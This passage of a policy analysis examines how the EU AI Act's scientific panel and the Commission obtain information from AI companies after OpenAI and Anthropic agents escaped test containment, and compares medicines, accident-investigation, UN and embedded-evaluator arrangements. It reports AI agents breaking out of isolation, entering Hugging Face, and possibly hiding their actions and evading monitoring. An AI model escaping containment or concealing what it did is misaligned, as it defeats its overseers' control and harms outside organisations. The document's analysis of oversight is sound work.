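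The European Commission says it asked both companies about all instances in which models breached containment, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. According to Uuk's summary, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about "all instances" may be the hardest to answer well, because a company can report only the breaches it has detected. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs. A company that reports no further breaches should explain how it searched, so that the Commission can judge whether the search was likely to find them.

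### Contributed questions and formal requests

On 25 November the European Commission said that since the special meeting the panel "has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information". This wording suggests that the requests were made under the Commission's ordinary power to check compliance in Article 91(1) of the Act, not through the panel's own route in Article 91(3).

| | Questions contributed in autumn 2026 | Formal panel request |
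|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to ask? | The AI Office | The rapporteur proposes, and the AI Office assesses |
| How many members must agree? | No minimum | 20 of 60 |
| What must the information serve? | The Commission's check on compliance | One of the panel's tasks |
| Must the panel show necessity and proportionality? | No | Yes |
| Must the Office give reasons for saying no? | No | Yes, if the request fails the test |
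| Must the Office report it to the AI Board? | No | Yes |
| May panel members read the answer? | They have no right to | The rapporteur and contributors may, if the Office accepts their safeguards |

The informal route is quicker than a formal request. By contributing questions, members could influence a request that the Office was already preparing or following up. The Office could have taken until 30 October to decide on a formal request, even if the panel had started it at the special meeting, the Commission had appointed a rapporteur at once, and 20 members had authorised the request within a week. It could have taken longer if it had asked the rapporteur for more details.

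It also meant that the panel did not have to argue that the request was necessary. In October the panel had no published task that depended on the incident records, so a rapporteur would have struggled to show that a refusal would prevent her from completing one. The Commission had an obvious reason to ask for the records, because it has to find out whether the providers met their duties.

But the Commission's purpose also limits what the panel can contribute. A question about how a company changed its risk assessment fits a compliance check. The question about models becoming harder to monitor probably does too, since a provider that can't follow what its model is doing will struggle to control the risks. Monitoring was discussed at the special meeting, so this question may have come from the panel, although the Commission has not said which questions did. If panel members wanted the same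 records to design a better containment test for the whole industry, they would need the formal route.

The biggest drawback is that members may never see the replies. If a company reported five breaches and said that none affected the EU, the expert who suggested the question would want to know how the company traced its agents' connections, and whether it checked for European customers of the organisations the agents entered. She couldn't suggest that follow-up without reading the reply. The AI Office may have staff who would notice the gap, but it would then be relying on its own expertise when the panel's would be most useful.

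Because panel members are bound to secrecy, the Office could perhaps choose to show the replies to a few of them. A provider might object that this bypasses the safeguards that apply to formal requests. At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the Office updated members on its first enforcement actions. The European Commission's account of the meeting does not mention any panel member having read the companies' answers.

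#### No public sign of a formal request

No formal request from the panel is public, nor is any refusal. The European Commission's page about the panel lists none. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes the Board's session of 18 November, where the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, presented the panel's work and participants discussed recent AI incidents. It mentions no report on requests from the panel.

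This is weak evidence on its own, because nothing obliges the Commission to publish such requests. The state of the panel's work is better evidence. When members first met in person, on 23 November, they were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A formal request needs a defined task and a rapporteur, and the panel may not have had either. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027, which gives member states their next obvious chance to ask.

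### Whether the Act covers models that escape from tests

The Commission can fine the two companies over the incidents only if the Act applied to what they were doing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception. Constantin reports that lawyers argue these provisions exclude the incidents because the models escaped during testing.

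The exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions" probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, but OpenAI and Anthropic intended to keep their agents in isolation.

#### The effects outside the laboratory

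According to Faisal, Commission officials argue that the exclusion stops protecting a company once its agent has effects outside the laboratory, for example on Hugging Face's users in the EU. The argument has some merit, because the legislators wanted to leave researchers free to experiment and probably did not intend to protect break-ins at other companies.

However, the wording of the Act counts against them. Article 2(8) excludes an activity whatever its results, so a test that goes badly wrong is still excluded. The same paragraph requires excluded activities to comply with other EU law, which suggests that the legislators expected other rules to deal with any harm. A court may also be reluctant to let the application of a law with large fines depend on whether an accident happens.

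#### The duty to assess risks

The Commission can argue more strongly from the duty to assess risks. Stanciuc writes, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would be hard to explain if events before release were irrelevant.

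Other parts of the Act also apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission once it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may happen during training. On the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen said that the Act covers "the whole life cycle" of these models (quoted in The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). A Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026) listed loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks under the Act.

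The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to providers, and that a developer becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. The article would then cover only those development risks that carry over into the released product, such as a hidden flaw from training. A prototype that never leaves the company would create no duties under Article 55, however dangerous it is. This reading is coherent, but under it the Act would barely apply to the most capable models during the months when a company uses them only internally.

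#### Models already on the market

The dispute may depend on whether the models were already on the EU market when they escaped, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends once a company places a model on the market. According to Faisal, Anthropic's first three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and he describes only the last as unreleased. If either of the others was already available in the EU, the exclusion would not cover the test of that model. Anthropic could still argue that it was testing a different version from the one on sale, such as one with fewer safeguards, but it would have to explain why the difference was large enough to make it a separate model.

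The Commission's case is therefore strongest where a company tested a model it was already selling. It is reasonable where a company sells some models with systemic risk and handled the risks of developing the next one badly, and weakest for a prototype the company never intended to release.

#### Fines for events in July

The companies could also object to being fined for the incidents they disclosed in July, because those happened before the Act's fines for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duties were already in force, so the Commission can still examine whether the companies met them. But a fine would be easier to defend for failings that continued after that date, so the Commission has a practical reason to ask what the companies have changed since.

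#### What the dispute means for information requests

This uncertainty is a poor reason to refuse an information request. The Commission can't decide whether the Act applies until it knows which models escaped, when the company released them and whether the incidents affected anyone in the EU. If the courts treat these requests like those in competition cases, it will be enough that the Commission could reasonably suppose the answers would help. A company that refused to answer would risk a fine if it was wrong about Article 2(8).

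The outcome matters more to the panel in the long run, because much of the evidence on loss of control comes from tests before release. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, a rapporteur could probably still ask how a provider had tested a model it later sold, but would find it much harder to get records about a model the provider had not released.

### Replies and possible proceedings

Both companies had replied by 4 December. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither the companies nor the Commission appears to have published the replies. People familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January, but it had not announced a decision. The rules for such proceedings have been in force since 10 August, as the Future of Life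 Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about matters such as computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter.

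Their point about verification applies to the October requests because the Commission asked the companies to describe their own failures. The Commission can compare the replies with what Hugging Face and other affected organisations know, but those organisations can't tell it about breaches that only the developer could have seen. A model evaluation under Article 92 couldn't reconstruct the events of July, but it could show whether current models still break out of a similar test environment. The Commission could appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

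## How other expert bodies obtain company information

University researchers, medicines committees and accident investigators also depend on information that companies hold. Some of them have stronger legal rights to it than the AI Act's scientific panel. Some outside testers of AI models have no such rights, yet see more than the panel ever might. The arrangements differ in who requests the information, who decides on the request, what the requester has to show, and what the company can refuse.

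### Researchers under the Digital Services Act

The panel's power most resembles one in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Article 40 lets academics obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures a platform takes against them.

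A researcher's application goes to the *digital services coordinator*, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and commit to publishing her results free of charge. She must also show that the data she wants are necessary for her research and proportionate to it. The coordinator then sends the platform a *reasoned request*, which the platform must answer.

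Article 91(3) of the AI Act uses much of the same language as the DSA, including "duly substantiated", but it gives the authority more discretion. The DSA requires the coordinator to issue the request if the researcher meets the conditions ("shall"), while the AI Act only allows the Commission to issue it ("may"). A university researcher who meets the DSA's conditions therefore has a firmer claim to a platform's data than the Commission's own experts have to a model provider's.

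The DSA also handles trade secrets differently, in that a platform can't refuse a request simply by claiming one. It has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way to give the researcher what she needs, such as less detailed data, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide. The AI Office could do something similar without changing the law, by using its request letter to invite the provider to suggest a safer form for any item the provider considers too sensitive.

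Researchers have been able to use this route since 29 October 2025, under a delegated act (a more detailed regulation) that the Commission adopted in July 2025. The act created a single online portal for applications and a mediation procedure for disputes. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application, compared with the AI Office's two weeks. A researcher who applied on the first day could therefore have waited until late February 2026 just for the request to go out.

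The delegated act also requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. Without one, it is hard to justify a request for records that nobody outside the company knows about, and the panel has the same problem with model providers. A similar overview from providers, listing the kinds of test records and incident logs they keep, would reveal few secrets and spare rapporteurs a lot of guessing.

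The early enforcement record is discouraging, even though it concerns a simpler part of Article 40, which lets researchers collect data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Trade secrets can't explain much of this resistance, because anyone with an account can see the data. A right to information evidently has little effect until an authority shows that it will enforce it.

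Panel members who work at universities could in principle use the DSA, for example to study how a chatbot built into a very large platform affects its users. They probably couldn't use it to get a developer's laboratory tests, because the law covers risks from the platform's service, not from AI development in general.

### Medicines and food safety

A company that wants to sell a new drug throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency, and the agency's committee for human medicines assesses the application. The committee therefore does not need a power to compel companies to provide information. It appoints the rapporteur from among its members, whereas the Commission chooses the AI panel's rapporteurs.

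Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, the committee has 210 days to give its opinion. Around day 120 it usually sends the company a list of questions, and the clock stops until the company answers. It often sends a second list around day 180 and stops the clock again. The committee does not have to prove that a question is necessary, and no other body decides whether it may ask. A company can argue that a question is scientifically misguided, but only to the same committee that will judge its drug.

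The company has two reasons to answer. The first is that delay postpones sales, by about €1 million a day if it expects to sell €365 million of the drug a year. An AI developer with the same income from a model already on the market keeps earning that income while it disputes a request, though it may be fined later.

The second reason, which probably matters more, is the burden of proof. The drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, so a missing answer counts against it. An AI developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine the developer. Missing evidence therefore tends to help the developer, unless the Commission fines it for not providing that evidence.

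The medicines agency keeps this advantage after approval. It can ask the company at any time for data showing that the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks, and the Commission can suspend or withdraw the approval. The AI Act also lets the Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn, but not solely because a developer has left a question from the panel unanswered.

The European Food Safety Authority's scientific panels work in much the same way. The authority has nine months to give its opinion on a *novel food*, such as an ingredient made from insects, but it can take longer if it asks the applicant for more information.

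EU food law also has a rule against hiding bad results. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the authority of any study they commission to support an application before the study begins, so the authority knows which studies to expect. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, the application is invalid and the company loses at least six months.

The AI panel could also learn about abandoned tests from a register like this. The register would have to be limited to the formal evaluations that a developer plans before a release. Developers run huge numbers of small automated tests, often within hours of thinking of them, and a register of them all would be too long to use.

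Confidentiality seldom limits what these experts can read. Disputes arise later, when someone outside the agency asks for the documents. In its 2020 judgment on PTC Therapeutics, the Court of Justice upheld the medicines agency's decision to release a clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how the release would harm it. Under the panel's rules, the AI Office considers trade secrets much earlier, when it decides whether three experts bound to secrecy may see a document.

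The approval system would be hard to transfer to AI. Even without clock stops, 210 days is longer than the interval between some developers' releases, and EU legislators chose not to require approval for AI models. A smaller step in the same direction would be to let the Commission treat an unanswered question as evidence against the provider, for example when deciding whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

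### Accident investigation

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial sites. Like the AI panel, it can't fine anyone or make rules, and it mainly gives advice. But Congress gave it the power to issue its own subpoenas for documents and testimony, order companies to answer written questions, and enter and inspect sites.

If a company refuses, the board needs a federal court to enforce the subpoena, which can be slow. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, its owner, Transocean, resisted several subpoenas, arguing that the board had no authority over an offshore rig. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014. The judges asked whether the investigation was within the board's authority, whether the information was reasonably relevant, and whether the demand was too broad or burdensome.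 That test is close to the one EU courts apply in competition cases, and much easier to meet than the condition in the panel's rules that a refusal "will prevent" the rapporteur's work.

A company can't withhold a document from the board just because it contains a trade secret, but it can ask the board to keep the secret out of the public record if it shows that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position. The law bars parties from using the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to limit what they disclose. A model provider has no comparable assurance that its answers to a panel request will stay out of an enforcement case.

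EU law gives similar powers to the national authorities that investigate air accidents. Their investigators can examine the wreckage, secure the flight recorders and question witnesses. The authorities must be independent of the regulators that certify aircraft and license airlines, since an accident may be partly the regulator's fault. The AI Office could have the same conflict of interest when a rapporteur asks for the records behind a safety report that the Office accepted.

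Accident investigators have permanent staff, laboratories and lawyers, so their powers would not suit a part-time panel as currently set up. They also begin work only after something has gone wrong, so they would be a good example for a body that investigates incidents like those of July 2026, but a weaker one for a body that advises on whether a new AI model is dangerous.

### The United Nations panel

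The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can't compel anyone to provide information, and it has no equivalent of the European Commission to do so on its behalf. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Even so, it published its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on 21 September 2026, before the EU's panel had held its special meeting on the subject.

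In its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done.

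The brief combines the facts of the incident with wider research on misaligned agents. The announcement mentions no unpublished records from either company. OpenAI had released its own report on the break-in in late August, so the panel probably relied on that and on other published accounts.

Published accounts are enough to support the finding on cybersecurity, because a test environment that lets hundreds of agents escape has plainly failed. The concern about training is harder to settle from the outside. To find out whether training taught these agents to hide their actions, the panel would want to know what OpenAI rewarded them for and whether earlier versions behaved the same way. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spoke of "serious questions" about how developers train agents. A rapporteur on the EU panel could at least ask for the records that might answer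 those questions.

However, the UN panel has more control over what it publishes. Its secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

### Voluntary access at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers can also give experts access voluntarily. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, several companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The resulting arrangements give a few testers access to much more than documents, but on terms that the companies were free to decline.

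#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders, who could publish their conclusions.

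The METR team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

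These terms are more generous than earlier ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, but METR could publish only the private information the companies approved.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. It could redact *any* non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The broader rights may have applied because work on the assessment began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories.

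*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more information than it had expected.

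The assessment also shows what an outsider can learn by comparing a company's public and private statements. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible for the company as a whole. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have inferred a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

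Anthropic defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. However, the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the result. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but argues that the terms fall well short of the pledge.

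*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, a selection of internal tests and many transcripts. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves which staff Transluce sends. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

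OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. The committee, which has authority over the company, will still receive the full report, including what is withheld from the public.

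Apollo Research has placed a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

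Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee carelessly gets the facts wrong. It also lets the company keep an engineer's honest admission out of the report, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A formal answer under the AI Act has an advantage here because the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading one.

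METR will study bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

#### Who sets the terms

These terms differ partly because the practice is new. In September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and office space. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive a dispute with Anthropic, which might not be true of a small non-profit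 with one big client.

The companies also choose their assessors and can decline to renew the arrangement. An assessor who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be tactful, much as a panel member who hopes for further tasks may be careful with the AI Office.

### How the EU panel compares

| Who asks | Who decides | What they must show | What the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel: the rapporteur, with 20 of 60 members | The AI Office and the Commission | Necessity and proportionality | Little, mainly legal advice and admissions of guilt |
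| DSA: a university researcher | The national coordinator | Necessity, proportionality, independence and data security | Nothing outright, but it can propose a substitute |
| EU medicines committee | The committee | Nothing | Any question, at the risk of losing approval |
| US Chemical Safety Board | The board, and a court if the company resists | Authority, relevance and a reasonable burden | Little, mainly legally privileged material |
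| UN panel | The company | Nothing | Everything |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fixed test | Individual requests |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fixed test | Anything beyond the agreed access |

The EU panel is not unusual in needing someone else's decision before it can see a company's records, since DSA researchers need one too. Its position is weaker than theirs mainly because the Commission can still decline after the rapporteur has met every condition. In one respect, the panel's position is much stronger than that of the UN panel or the embedded assessors, because a provider can't simply refuse once the Commission has asked.

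The panel can also use what the voluntary assessors publish to find out what evidence exists. METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI declined. A rapporteur advising on how fast AI is accelerating its own development could name the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted and point out that METR's conclusions depended on it. That would help considerably in proving necessity for a document she has never seen. Anthropic could still argue that records about unreleased models fall outside the Act.

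Some panel members may already know some of what the panel would ask a company. Marius Hobbhahn, who sits on the panel, runs Apollo Research, whose team is now inside OpenAI. He presumably can't share anything he learns there under OpenAI's terms with the rest of the panel. He would also be an awkward rapporteur for a request to OpenAI or one of its competitors. The panel would need to make a formal request to get the same facts in a form its rapporteur could use.

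If developers expect the panel to ask for whatever they show to outside testers, they may show the testers less. A rapporteur can reduce this risk by asking for the company's own records rather than the testers' notes and drafts. The company has its own records whether or not it gives testers access, so it would gain little by refusing them.
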